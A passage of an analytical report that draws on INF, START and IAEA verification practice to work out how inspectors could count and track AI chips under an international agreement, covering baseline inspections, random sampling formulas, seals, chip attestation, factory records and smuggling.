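A team can do 80 hours of work a day, so it would need two days at each site. With two days for travel and one for preparation, each site takes five days, so a team could cover 12 sites in the 60 days INF allowed. Eleven teams, or 110 inspectors, could finish all 130 sites in that time.

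| | Inspectors | Maximum inspector-days in 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| INF, American side | 200 | 12,000 |
| Norland, 100 servers opened per site | 110 | 6,600 |
| Norland, every server opened | 440 | 26,400 |

Opening every server would raise the time per site from five days to about 20, so the time depends heavily on how large a sample of servers inspectors have to open. Operators could use software to list every serial number in minutes, but inspectors would still have to open some servers to check the list.

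On these assumptions, the number of inspectors is not a serious obstacle, but finding suitable people might be harder. The inspection agency of 1988 could draw on missile crews and military linguists, whereas most people who know the inside of an AI data center work for the companies under inspection or their competitors.

### Starting with the largest sites

If Norland's remaining chips are spread over thousands of smaller sites, inspectors could work in three phases.

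| Phase | Sites | Chips | Share of declared chips | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 days | 130 with more than 10,000 chips | 3.9 million | 78% | Full team at every site |
| Next six months | 300 with 1,000 to 10,000 chips | 750,000 | 15% | Smaller team at every site |
| Rest of the first year | 3,500 with fewer than 1,000 chips | 350,000 | 7% | Written declaration, with visits to a few |

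The first phase would cover more than three-quarters of the chips by visiting about 3 percent of the sites. It would also begin with the sites best suited to checks using satellites and power records. If the second phase takes five inspectors three days per site, it would need 4,500 inspector-days, which is more than half the first phase's total, to cover less than a fifth of the chips.

If inspectors visit the large sites first, an owner could move chips from one of them to a small site that won't be inspected for months. Inspections can still happen in phases, but every operator should report its stock as of the same date, as the INF parties did on June 1, 1988, and report later transfers. If 5,000 chips then leave a large site, they have to appear at another site on the list, or the total will fall.

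A government might also inflate its declaration. The INF parties gained nothing by overstating their missiles, because they had to destroy them all. But if an AI agreement froze each country's computing power at its current level, a higher initial count would mean a higher permanent limit. A government might then declare broken chips as working ones, or move the same servers between two sites so that they were counted twice. Inspectors would detect the double counting if they sampled serial numbers at both sites.

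### Moving chips before the count

Chips can disappear while governments are still negotiating an agreement or waiting for its ratification. INF's baseline inspections began less than seven months after signature, but START I's began more than three and a half years after. If the leading AI systems became 2.5 times as powerful each year, they would be about 27 times as powerful after a delay as long as START I's, and much of the hardware in the first declaration would be gone.

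Both treaties used data from a date before signature. An AI agreement could do the same, using a date that operators did not know in advance. Each operator would declare what it held on that date and what it holds now, and document any difference. Electricity bills would help to check these declarations. If Fenmoor drew 28 megawatts in January and 14 in March, its operator would have to explain why the load had halved. As soon as talks begin, governments could also order companies to preserve sales and transfer records.

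The INF rule against movement during an inspection would be weaker at a data center, because servers are easier to remove unnoticed than missile launchers. Satellites had some chance of detecting an SS-20 launcher leaving a site, but two people can take a server out of a rack and put it in a van. If that takes ten minutes, 20 pairs could remove 1,080 servers, with 8,640 chips, in the nine hours that INF escorts had to bring inspectors to a site. If the operator obeyed it, a ban on movement after the first hour would limit the loss to 120 servers.

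The ban should therefore cover every vehicle large enough to carry a server, and last until the inspectors finish counting, not just until they arrive. Cameras installed at the loading docks before the baseline begins could record whether anything left. Inspectors could also compare the site's power use in the hours before and after they named it for inspection. An operator might still attribute a sudden drop to maintenance, but the inspectors would know which racks to check first.

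## Inspections after the baseline: quotas, serial numbers and random samples

After the baseline inspections, each INF party could keep inspecting the other's sites until 2001, up to a yearly quota. START I and New START also capped the number of inspections.

| | INF | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota for each side | 20 a year for three years, 15 for the next five, 10 for the last five | 28 a year | 18 a year |
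| What the quota covered | Declared and former sites | 15 visits for updated data and suspect sites, 10 for warheads, 3 for former sites | 10 visits to bases with deployed weapons (Type One), 8 to other sites (Type Two) |
| Notice before the team landed | 16 hours | 16 hours | 32 hours |
| Time on site | 24 hours | Usually 24 hours | 24 hours |

The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, an American commentary, gives the START I figures. The suspect sites were plants, on an agreed list, where a party might secretly assemble mobile missiles. Each year, no facility had to accept more than two data-update or suspect-site inspections, and no base had to accept more than two warhead inspections.

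Visits fell from 28 a year under START I to 18 under New START, but the number of sites fell faster. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* puts it at about 70 under START I and 35 under New START, so yearly visits per site rose from about 0.4 to about 0.5. Each New START visit to a base also covered more, because it combined a warhead count with a check on the other missiles there.

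START I allowed several kinds of inspection outside its quota. A party could visit any new facility within 60 days of hearing about it, and up to 40 percent of the bases that had taken part in an exercise with mobile missiles. New START counted most such visits, including those to confirm eliminations, toward its quota of 18 inspections.

The parties did not always use their inspection quotas quickly. According to *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*, the United States had made 14 inspections and Russia 12 by October of the treaty's second year, which ended the following February. The United States had used nine of its ten visits to bases with deployed weapons, but only five of its eight other visits. Holding some visits back gives staff at any site that could still be inspected a reason to keep accurate records.

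### One New START inspection, step by step

Suppose American inspectors visit a Russian base with 46 missiles in silos. The latest data also list two spare missiles, with unique identifiers 4417 and 4420, at the base's maintenance facility. The base and the numbers are invented, but the procedure follows the treaty and its *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*.

1. **Choosing the base.** Analysts in Washington compare the latest data update with notifications and satellite images. An official American briefing, *New START Inspection & Escort 101*, presents the data exchange as the basis for planning a mission. The team then travels through a staging point in Germany or Japan.
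2. **Announcing the visit.** At least 32 hours before the team lands, Washington tells Moscow that it is coming, but not which site it will inspect.
3. **Naming the base.** The team leader has four hours after landing to give the Russian escorts the site and the type of inspection in writing. The base then has an hour to stop missiles from leaving, and the escorts have 24 hours to get the team there.
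4. **Hearing the host's figures.** The base staff tell the inspectors how many missiles are present and how many warheads each one carries. If anyone has added or demolished a building for missiles, the escorts hand over a new site diagram.
5. **Checking one deployed missile.** The inspectors pick a silo, read the identifier displayed on or near it, and count the warheads under their covers. They can confirm the silo's coordinates with a satellite receiver that the Russian side supplies.
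6. **Reading the other identifiers.** At the maintenance facility, the inspectors read the number on each spare missile from a spot that an escort chooses.
7. **Comparing and signing.** The team checks the numbers against the database and writes a report, which both sides sign. If an object has raised a question, an escort photographs it with a measuring stick beside it, and the prints go into the report.

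Suppose the inspectors read 4417 and 4431 on the two spare missiles. The count is right, and silo-based missiles had no such numbers under START I, so an inspector at a silo base then would have found nothing wrong. But the database lists missile 4431 at another base and 4420 here. Russia may have swapped the two missiles and sent the notification late, or it may have moved 4420 to an undeclared location. The United States can ask Russia where 4420 is now, and inspectors can check the answer on a later visit.

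### What a unique identifier proves

START I required identifiers only on certain missiles, mainly those for mobile launchers. Inspectors read them from the launch canister, according to the US State Department's *Annex 6 to the Inspection Protocol*. New START extended the requirement to every long-range missile and heavy bomber. Each country applied the identifiers to its own weapons with its own technology and chose their size, but could never change them. The United States planned to use its bombers' existing tail numbers.

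The serial number went on the missile's first stage. Nobody could read it there once the missile was in a canister or silo, so the owner repeated it on the canister and on or near the launcher, and inspectors usually read one of these copies. They could confirm that the number beside silo 12 matched the database entry, but they relied on the owner's assurance that the missile inside carried the same number.

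Identifiers mainly prevented double counting. Without them, Russia could have shown the same spare missile to two inspection teams at two bases, and both counts would have been correct. Identifiers also made it harder to justify a missile in the wrong place, because its owner could not claim that a missile with no number, or with a number assigned to another base in the database, was one of those declared at that site.

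An identifier did not show how many warheads a missile carried or help inspectors find an undeclared missile. Its security also depended on the method of marking. A Russian factory could have painted the same number on two missiles, but this would have been risky because the second missile would not have had its own entry in the database and would have had to stay hidden from inspectors and satellites for years.

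Chips already have serial numbers, but a copied chip number is more useful to a cheat than a copied missile number. Someone could remove 1,000 fast chips from a data center and replace them with old or broken ones marked with the same numbers. The replacements would sit in racks among thousands of chips that look the same. To use a copied SS-25 number, a cheat would have needed a fake that looked like a 20-meter missile.

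### From a full count to a sample

Inspectors can count all nine launchers at a base like Postavy, but a site with 100,000 chips has 12,500 eight-chip servers. At 20 minutes each, the rate assumed for Norland's baseline, a ten-person team would need 52 working days to open them all. Inspectors could instead check a random sample large enough that it would probably reveal a serious fraud. Yonadav Shavit proposed this for AI chips in 2023, and Baker used a slightly different version of his equation the same year.

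The inspectors pick serial numbers at random from the site's declared list, and the operator has to show them those chips. Suppose the list has *N* chips, and *M* of them are no longer at the site.

- The chance that one randomly chosen chip is present is 1 − *M*/*N*.
- If the inspectors make *n* independent choices, the chance that every chosen chip is present, so that they miss the fraud, is (1 − *M*/*N*)ⁿ.
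- If they want to detect the fraud with probability *p*, they can accept a chance of missing it of 1 − *p*. They therefore need (1 − *M*/*N*)ⁿ = 1 − *p*.
- Taking logarithms of both sides gives the sample size:

*n* = log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *M*/*N*)

If 1,000 of 100,000 declared chips are missing, inspectors must check *n* = log(0.1) / log(0.99) = 229.1, rounded up to 230 chips, for a 90 percent chance of detection.

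| Missing from 100,000 chips | Checks for a 90% chance of detection | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 45 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 230 | 459 |
| 100 | 2,302 | 4,603 |
| 10 | 23,025 | 46,050 |

When the missing share is small, the 90 percent column is close to 2.3 × *N*/*M*, and the 99 percent column is twice that. The sample size therefore depends on the share of chips missing, not on the size of the site. A site with a million chips also needs 230 checks in the 90 percent column if 10,000 are missing. At a site of a given size, a theft one-tenth as large takes about ten times as many checks to catch.

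The formula allows for inspectors picking the same chip twice, which they would avoid in practice, so it slightly overestimates the number of checks needed. If ten chips are missing, about 20,600 checks without repeats would be enough, compared with 23,025 in the table.

If 1,000 chips were missing, the inspectors would have a 90 percent chance of noticing, so finding all 230 sampled chips present does not prove that fewer than 1,000 are missing. An owner who removes 200 chips has about a 63 percent chance of passing the same test.

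Inspectors also cannot use this sample to find chips that the operator never listed. To find those, they have to choose places in the hall at random, read the serial numbers there and check them against the list. Baker treats the two as separate kinds of inspection, one for diversion and one for undeclared items. The same formula applies to the second kind, with *N* as the number of chips in the hall and *M* as the number not on the list. This inspection covers only chips in rooms that the inspectors can enter, so they also need to search the rest of the building.

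### Servers, seals and the time limit

Each server holds eight chips, and an owner who diverts chips will probably take whole servers. In that case all eight chips are either present or gone, so once an inspector has read one serial number in a server, reading the other seven adds no evidence. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting that 125 of 12,500 servers are missing, inspectors therefore have to check 230 servers, rather than the 29 it would take to read 230 serial numbers.

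At 20 minutes each, that takes 77 hours of work, or about a day for ten people. Looking for 100 missing chips would take the same team nearly ten days. The 24 hours the missile treaties allowed would be enough to look for a large diversion, but not a small one. An agreement could allow two or three days at the largest sites, or let inspectors use faster checks.

One such check is to use seals. A New START team could bring 100 numbered tamper-proof seals and three rolls of tape that shows if someone has lifted it. If inspectors sealed each rack during the baseline inspection, an unbroken seal on a later visit would indicate that nobody had removed a server. With four servers in a rack, a site of 100,000 chips would need about 3,100 seals. Baker notes that the IAEA checked 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020, so 3,100 would be a lot for one site, but manageable.

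Data-center staff would have to break some seals for repairs. Brackwell sends away about 300 faulty chips each month. If each one came from a different rack, staff would break nearly a tenth of the seals every month. The operator would have to record each broken seal, and inspectors could then check those racks and a random sample of the others.

### How the assumptions can fail

The formula assumes that the inspectors choose at random, that they can reach every chip they choose, and that nobody can copy a serial number.

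Random sampling fails if the operator can predict or influence the sample. Inspectors who are short of time may take the racks nearest the door, and an operator who expects this will keep those racks in order. An operator who receives the list of chosen chips a day early can bring missing ones back from another site. The inspectors should therefore draw the numbers after they arrive and reveal them a few at a time. If the host suspects them of targeting a particular customer, each side can write down a secret number and a computer can use the sum to make the selection, so that neither side can steer the result alone.

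An operator may have an excuse for not showing inspectors a chosen chip, such as that a customer refuses to have the rack opened or that the chip is on a truck to the repair firm. Suppose the operator declares 5 percent of the chips off limits, and the 1 percent that are missing are all in that group. A sample of 230 will then contain about 11 refusals, and every chip that the inspectors do see will be in order. Inspectors should therefore count each refused chip as missing until the operator produces it. Baker suggests another safeguard, borrowed from the IAEA, of requiring sites to keep chips for a minimum period after receiving them, so that an operator could not claim that a chosen chip had just arrived and already left.

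Copied serial numbers are the most damaging failure because a sample of any size can miss them. If 1,000 worthless chips carry the numbers of 1,000 missing ones, inspectors can check all 100,000 chips and still find every listed number. They need to confirm that the object carrying the number is the chip that left the factory. A speed test would expose a broken or obsolete substitute, and an electronic identity built into the chip would be better.

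If clerical errors make one declared chip in a thousand appear to be missing, a sample of 230 has a 21 percent chance of including at least one such chip, and a sample of 2,302 will include two or three on average. Treating every mismatch as a violation would therefore lead to frequent false accusations. Inspectors should instead give the operator a few days to trace each missing chip, and take a larger sample if there are more mismatches than the usual error rate would explain.

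### Choosing sites as well as chips

The sampling formula applies to one site, or to a whole country if inspectors can reach any chip in it, which a yearly inspection quota prevents. Norland has 130 sites with an average of 30,000 chips each. Suppose it diverts 10,000 chips from them, and inspectors visit 18 randomly chosen sites a year.

If Norland takes about 77 chips from every site, each visit gives the inspectors a small chance of finding one missing, but 50 checks per visit, or 900 in the year, give them a 90 percent chance of catching the fraud. If Norland takes all 10,000 from one site, a third of that site's chips are gone, and six checks there would probably reveal the fraud. But the inspectors have only a 14 percent chance of going there that year. Norland would therefore do better to take the chips from one site, and checking more chips on each visit would hardly help the inspectors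 catch it.

At 18 visits a year, inspectors would need 16 years to have a 90 percent chance of visiting any particular site. Data centers would have replaced their chips several times by then. New START's ratio of about one visit for every two sites would give Norland 67 visits a year. The chance of visiting a particular site would then be 52 percent in one year and 89 percent in three. A chip agreement should therefore set its quota as a share of declared sites, so that the number of visits grows with the industry.

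The inspection staff would be modest. If each visit takes ten inspectors five days, including travel, 67 visits take 3,350 inspector-days, or full-time work for about 17 people at 200 inspection days a year each. The host also needs escorts, and the operators lose some working time.

Inspectors would choose some sites because of leads, such as satellite images or a strange figure in the data. But if they followed only such leads, an owner who left no visible trace would avoid inspection. Choosing sites at random for half the visits would give every site some chance of being inspected.

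### Baker's estimate of the total burden

Baker applied the formula to the whole world. He assumed 2.5 billion AI chips, a deliberately high number, and a violation that needed 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. For a 90 percent chance of detection, inspectors would have to check 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year.

He compared this with the work of the IAEA in three ways:

| | IAEA | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
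| Sites and inspections | About 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020 | 100 to 1,000 large data centers, not all with advanced AI chips |
| Items checked each year | 25,000 seals and perhaps 140,000 other items | 58,000 to 580,000 chips |
| Lost output, as a share of the world economy | 0.002% | 0.006% |

The figure of 140,000 is based on the assumption that inspectors check 250 items per site at 80 percent of 700 nuclear facilities. To estimate lost output, Baker assumed that a nuclear plant stops for two days a year and that checking one chip takes 100 chips out of use for a day. He also treated AI chips as if they produced the entire world economy, which greatly overstates the loss. He concluded that inspecting chips would cost less than the IAEA's work or roughly the same, with "roughly the same" meaning less than ten times as much. He called the approximations extremely rough and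 warned against treating them as robust predictions.

The estimates date from 2023 and depend heavily on how many chips a violation needs. Baker's lower figure of 10,000 was cautious for the time, since Google had trained its PaLM model on about 6,000 chips over two months. Newer chips are several times as fast, so a violator needs fewer. If 1,000 chips were enough, the number of checks would rise to 5.8 million, and the lost output to about 30 times the IAEA's.

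The number of checks also depends on how long a violator would need the chips. Baker assumed a year, so one round of checks a year would be enough. A training run can finish in 90 days, and catching one that short would take four rounds a year, or 232,000 to 2.3 million checks under his other assumptions.

Other changes would reduce the burden. A world with 2.5 billion AI chips is still far off. If 10,000 of Norland's 5 million chips were missing, a national sample of 1,151 would have a 90 percent chance of including at least one of them. Assuming that each check takes 100 chips out of use for a day is also generous. Stopping a single eight-chip server for an hour would make the loss 300 times smaller. His conclusion that the direct costs are manageable therefore holds up fairly well for large violations, but not for an agreement like MIRI's, whose register starts just above 16 H100s.

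### Electronic identity

A printed serial number is easy to copy, but a secret inside the chip is much harder. Nvidia puts a different secret key into each H100 during manufacture and keeps a public record that corresponds to it. The chip can use the key to sign messages without revealing it. This allows *remote attestation*, in which a chip proves its identity and the state of its software to a computer elsewhere:

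1. The inspectors' computer sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip adds information about its software and signs the whole message with its secret key.
3. The inspectors' computer checks the signature against the manufacturer's public record for that chip.

Because the number is new each time, an operator cannot replay an old answer. A site could test all 100,000 chips this way in minutes, so inspectors would not need a sample. Replacing a stolen chip with a relabeled one would fail, because the replacement would lack the right key.

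The weakness is that the owner has the chip and plenty of time to attack it. In October 2025, a group including researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. They used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read data passing between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted signing keys for Intel and AMD processors from that data, and showed that this also undermined the assurances provided by Nvidia chips used with those processors. Companies had designed these features mainly to protect a customer's data from outsiders and cloud staff, but arms-control negotiators would have to assume that a government was helping the attacker.

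Each government would also have to trust the manufacturer, which keeps the record of valid keys. Beijing may doubt Nvidia's record, and Washington would doubt Huawei's. A government could press a domestic company to issue duplicate keys for chips the government wanted to hide.

### Electronic location

Attestation alone does not show where a chip is, so *location verification* measures how long the chip takes to return a signed answer to a challenge from a computer at a known place. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. If the answer arrives two milliseconds after the challenge was sent, the signal has traveled at most 400 kilometers there and back, so the chip is no more than 200 kilometers from the computer. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make the answer arrive sooner than the signal could travel.

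This is precise enough to show that a chip is in the wrong part of the world, so it appeals to people trying to stop smuggling. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. That December, Nvidia said it was developing software that customers could choose to install to monitor their chips, including their location. Chinese officials have been suspicious of the idea. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, contained a back door.

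The method is too coarse for an inspection system based on sites. A radius of 200 kilometers encloses about 125,000 square kilometers. Using several computers in different places would narrow this area, but delays in the network and inside the chip would widen it again. An owner could move 10,000 chips from Fenmoor to an undeclared hall 20 kilometers away with little visible change in the timing.

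Inspectors could locate a chip more precisely with a sealed device inside the data center. A signal travels one kilometer of fiber and back in about 10 microseconds, so a fast enough exchange between the device and the chip could tie the chip to a particular campus. The chip would have to answer much faster than normal signing allows. Someone would also have to visit the site to install the device and return to check that nobody had moved it.

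### Whether electronic checks could replace visits

Electronic checks could do most of the counting. If every declared chip had to respond to a daily check, inspectors would detect a diversion much sooner than they would with yearly visits. The owner of any chip that didn't respond would have to explain why.

Remote checks could not replace visits altogether. Nobody would know to query undeclared chips, and many older chips lack the necessary features. Inspectors would also have to look for tampering. Baker's plan relies on mechanisms built into chips, but he still expects inspectors to visit data centers and examine randomly chosen chips for tampering. The sampling formula also works for this, with *M* as the number of altered chips.

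Inspectors could combine the two methods. Suppose 200 of a site's 100,000 chips do not respond to the roll call. Inspectors would ask to see all 200, most of which would be broken or in storage. They would then pick 230 of the remaining servers at random and examine them for signs of tampering. If 1 percent of the servers had been tampered with, this sample would give inspectors a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

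## Tracking production and finding undeclared sites

If inspectors visit all 130 large sites that Norland has declared and find every declared chip in place, they know that the 130 entries are true, but not whether there is a 131st site. Random sampling doesn't help, because inspectors can only sample sites they know about. General Lajoie acknowledged this limit soon after the INF baseline inspections ended. In an interview that Harahan quotes, he said that a visit raised confidence about one site, but that INF was "not an anytime/anywhere regime".

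Undeclared sites worried American officials even more under START I. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) explains that the United States did not know how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had built before the treaty took effect, so some could have stayed hidden and uncounted.

### What the IAEA missed in Iraq

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research center, and found the declared reactor fuel where it should have been. In other buildings at Tuwaitha, and at undeclared sites such as Tarmiya, Iraqi scientists were secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Routine inspections covered only agreed points where Iraq had declared nuclear material. The agency could request a special inspection elsewhere, but it had no evidence to justify one.

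The scale of Iraq's nuclear program became clear only after the country lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. That June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a site that Iraqi guards had kept them from entering.

The IAEA's board responded in 1997 by approving the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that states can choose to accept. States that accept it must declare more of their nuclear industry, including exports of specialized equipment. Inspectors can also visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material.

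A data-center agreement could repeat the mistake made at Tuwaitha if it let inspectors into the declared halls at Fenmoor but not the building next door. Inspectors should be able to enter any building on a declared campus that has enough power for a cluster. Nuclear inspectors can also wipe surfaces to check for traces of nuclear material, but there is no equivalent test for chips. An empty hall may still have racks and heavy cables, but inspectors could not tell from these which chips were there.

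### Keeping weapons visible to satellites

INF (treaty text, Reagan Library, 1987) and START I (US State Department, *START Treaty*) prohibited interference with satellites and concealment that would impede verification. Both allowed normal cover at missile bases, including shelters that protected missiles from the weather. An SS-25 garage could therefore legally hide its contents, but each side could ask the other to display them.

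| | INF | START I |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a year | 6 | 7 |
| Weapons on display | Long-range missiles on road-mobile launchers | Road-mobile launchers, rail-mobile launchers or bombers |
| Start | Within 6 hours of the request | Within 12 hours of the request |
| End | 12 hours after the request | 18 hours after the request |
| Main restriction | One base at a time | No base more than twice a year |

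Even if the host waited until the deadline, satellites had six hours to photograph the weapons. Under INF, crews also had to move the launchers with their missiles out of the garages.

START I also restricted what each side could build, which made satellite images easier to interpret. Road-mobile launchers had to be based in areas of no more than five square kilometers, with at most ten launchers in each. The garages there could not have room for more launchers than the declared number, so an extra garage was a violation even if it was empty.

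An AI agreement could similarly limit how much power and cooling a site has beyond what its declared chips need. Companies often build this capacity before their chips arrive, so the limit would need a temporary exception for sites under construction.

The parties also monitored each other's missile tests by radio. START I required missiles to broadcast their flight measurements during tests, and allowed each side to encrypt or withhold them on only a few tests a year. Analysts could use the measurements to estimate how much a missile could carry, but an AI training run broadcasts no comparable data.

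Satellites were less useful at missile factories. According to the Congressional Research Service, satellites could not watch a plant all the time, and heavy traffic made it hard to tell which vehicles carried missiles. The negotiators therefore put inspectors at the gates.

### Portal monitoring at Votkinsk and Magna

In *portal monitoring*, inspectors stationed permanently at a factory watch everything leaving it that is large enough to matter. INF let each side station up to 30 inspectors at one plant. They could watch the exits and patrol the fence, but could not go inside.

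American inspectors went to Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors went to a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile. By then, the Magna plant made nothing resembling a banned missile. Washington offered it for reciprocity, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

Once all the equipment was working, a missile left Votkinsk as follows:

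1. Soviet officials announced that a railcar carrying a missile would be leaving.
2. The inspectors stopped the railcar at the gate and measured it.
3. The railcar passed through CargoScan, an X-ray system that showed the size of the missile stages inside the canister.
4. The inspectors checked the second stage, which was 3.07 meters long on an SS-25 and 2.87 meters on an SS-20.
5. Up to eight times a year, they could have a canister opened and look inside.

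At Magna, 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Americans had to declare any vehicle large enough to hold a Pershing II first stage and send it out by a special road. Soviet inspectors then measured the cargo with a tape and a fixed rod. The limits were initially 3.68 meters in length and 1.02 meters in diameter, so the inspectors could ignore most of the traffic.

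Inspections at both gates began in July 1988, but getting CargoScan to work took almost two years. On March 1, 1990, Soviet officials refused to let the Americans scan a railcar, objecting to the safety procedures and the storage of the recordings. The railcar stayed in a building in the American compound until March 9, when the Soviet side removed it. The inspectors were able to look inside its canister, but two more missiles left that day without a scan. Secretary of State James Baker protested, and experts from both countries spent five days at the plant working out new procedures. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the scanner was in use by the end of the month.

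INF portal monitoring ended on May 31, 2001, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, but American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk under START I until December 2009. New START replaced them with a notification at least 48 hours before a missile left the factory. By then Russia was adding only six or seven mobile missiles a year. Any missiles hidden before START I would also have been aging, probably without proper maintenance, according to the Congressional Research Service.

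Inspectors at a plant's gate could count only what left after they arrived. Missiles that had left earlier, or that came from other factories, required other checks.

### Suspect sites under START I

START I relied on suspect-site inspections for some of the other factories, covering three sites on each side. The Federation of American Scientists lists the American sites as Aerojet in Sacramento, the Hercules plant at Magna and Hill Air Force Base in Utah. The sites in the former Soviet Union were Petropavlovsk in Kazakhstan, and Bershet' and Zlatoust in Russia.

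The name "suspect-site inspections" in START I is misleading, because inspectors could visit only sites on an agreed list, from which the two governments later removed Bershet'. These inspections would not have covered a secret factory elsewhere, although satellites or spies might have found it. New START had no such list.

For chips, a similar list could include plants that assemble AI servers and large buildings that already have the power and cooling for a cluster, such as former cryptocurrency mines. Inspectors would also need a way to visit unlisted sites, since a government hiding a cluster would know from the list which places to avoid.

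### The SS-23 and the 9M729

In early 1990, East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23 missiles, a type that INF banned. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had them too. The three countries together had 72, compared with the 239 that the Soviet Union destroyed under the treaty. Moscow had transferred the missiles before signing, and argued that it did not have to declare them because they belonged to its allies. American officials accused it of negotiating in bad faith.

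INF inspectors could visit Soviet bases in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, but not those countries' own bases. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* notes that the allies on both sides destroyed their short-range missiles voluntarily between 1991 and 2002, without INF inspections.

An owner could keep chips out of the declarations by transferring them to a partner in a country outside the agreement before the first declaration, even if every party reported its own territory accurately. States should therefore also report chips that their companies own or control abroad, and large transfers made in the years before signature.

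The failure involving Russia's 9M729 cruise missile was different because Russia developed the missile after INF inspections ended in 2001. The dates below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | Russia probably begins secret development |
| 2008 | Washington notices activity that raises concerns, according to press reports |
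| 2013 | American officials raise the matter with Russia |
| July 2014 | The State Department publicly accuses Russia of a violation |
| By 2015 | Russia completes the flight tests |
| December 2016 | Russia apparently deploys the missile |
| Late 2017 | The United States publicly names the missile as the 9M729 |

According to the US Director of National Intelligence, Russia first tested the missile to well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher, but to less than 500 kilometers. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range. Russia denied this and said the missile flew less than 480 kilometers in a test at its maximum range.

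American intelligence found the missile before its deployment, but about six years passed between the first reported suspicions and the public accusation. A data center could replace all its chips in that time. The tests also have a close parallel in computing, since two clusters can each be legal alone but exceed a limit once connected.

### An account of a country's chips

The equation behind the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material also works for chips:

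**opening stock + receipts − shipments − destruction = closing stock**

A country's closing stock of chips should equal its opening stock plus imports and domestic production, minus exports. If the declared closing stock differs from that figure, someone has to explain the difference. The IAEA expects small differences in nuclear material accounts because measurements of powders and liquids are inexact. Chips can be counted, so a gap points to a mistake in the records, a loss or a diversion.

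Suppose Norland has 5 million declared chips at the start of the year after its baseline. The 100,000 chips that investigators could not explain stay on a separate list.

| | Older models | Newer models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 5,000,000 | 0 | 5,000,000 |
| Receipts | + 200,000 | + 1,500,000 | + 1,700,000 |
| Shipments | − 150,000 | − 50,000 | − 200,000 |
| Destruction | − 600,000 | 0 | − 600,000 |
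| **Expected closing stock** | **4,450,000** | **1,450,000** | **5,900,000** |
| **Declared closing stock** | **4,460,000** | **1,380,000** | **5,840,000** |
| **Difference** | **+ 10,000** | **− 70,000** | **− 60,000** |

The total is 60,000 chips short, about 1 percent. The separate columns show that 70,000 newer chips are missing and that a surplus of 10,000 older ones offsets part of this shortage in the total. The surplus may be chips that an owner reported as destroyed but kept using.

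Suppose the chip makers' records show that 30,000 of the missing chips left the factory in the last week of December and reached Norland's data centers in January. That leaves 40,000 still missing. If each is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, together they have the computing power of 100,000 H100s, more than five times that of Fenmoor. Investigators would trace them the same way they traced the missing chips in the baseline, starting with the first buyers.

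The equation can also balance when chips are missing. If Norland reports destroying 600,000 chips but destroys only 540,000, it can hide the other 60,000 without leaving a gap. Each figure therefore needs evidence from someone else:

| Figure | False entry that would hide chips | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | Too low | Makers' earlier sales records |
| Receipts | Too low | Records of exporters and factories |
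| Shipments | Too high | The receiving country's declaration |
| Destruction | Too high | Inspectors who record serial numbers and watch a sample |
| Closing stock | Too high | Inspections of declared sites |

Chips missing from the opening stock may matter less over time, as hidden missiles did. If the leading systems grow 2.5-fold a year, a hidden cluster that matches the leader today will have less than a sixth of the leader's computing power in two years. But if an agreement stops that growth, the hidden cluster keeps its advantage for as long as its chips work.

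### Counting chips at the factory

Because so few companies make AI chips, the factory is a good place to start counting them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply nearly all the fast memory that goes with them. Packaging plants join the processor and memory, and an agreement could require each finished chip to be registered there.

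Inspectors could not rely on monitoring a factory gate, as they did for missiles at Votkinsk, because a person can carry several AI chips in a bag, while a missile stage needed a railcar. Inspectors would have to compare production records instead.

About 60 chips the size of an H100 fit on one *wafer*, the silicon disc that chips are made on. A plant that processes 10,000 wafers can therefore make at most about 600,000 chips. If it reports 400,000 good ones, inspectors can ask for evidence that the other 200,000 were defective. Each H100 also needs five stacks of memory, so 400,000 chips need 2 million stacks. If the memory makers delivered 2.5 million, the plant should have 500,000 left over. If those are missing, the plant may have used them to make up to 100,000 undeclared chips.

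Many of the important plants are in Taiwan and South Korea, so a treaty between Washington and Beijing would not give inspectors access to them. INF had a similar problem with missiles based in allied countries, and *Implementing the INF-Treaty* notes that inspections there needed the hosts' consent. Taiwan would be harder, because Beijing claims the island and would object to any arrangement that treated Taiwan as a state.

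A factory's records can also give the correct number of chips but the wrong end user. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million processor dies that ended up with Huawei, despite American restrictions. The orders had come through other companies.

Resale and smuggling make the records even less reliable once chips leave the factory. In 2025, the think tank Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced they had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. A registry of transfers would make smuggling harder, but a smuggler can stop reporting after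 a sale that looks legal.

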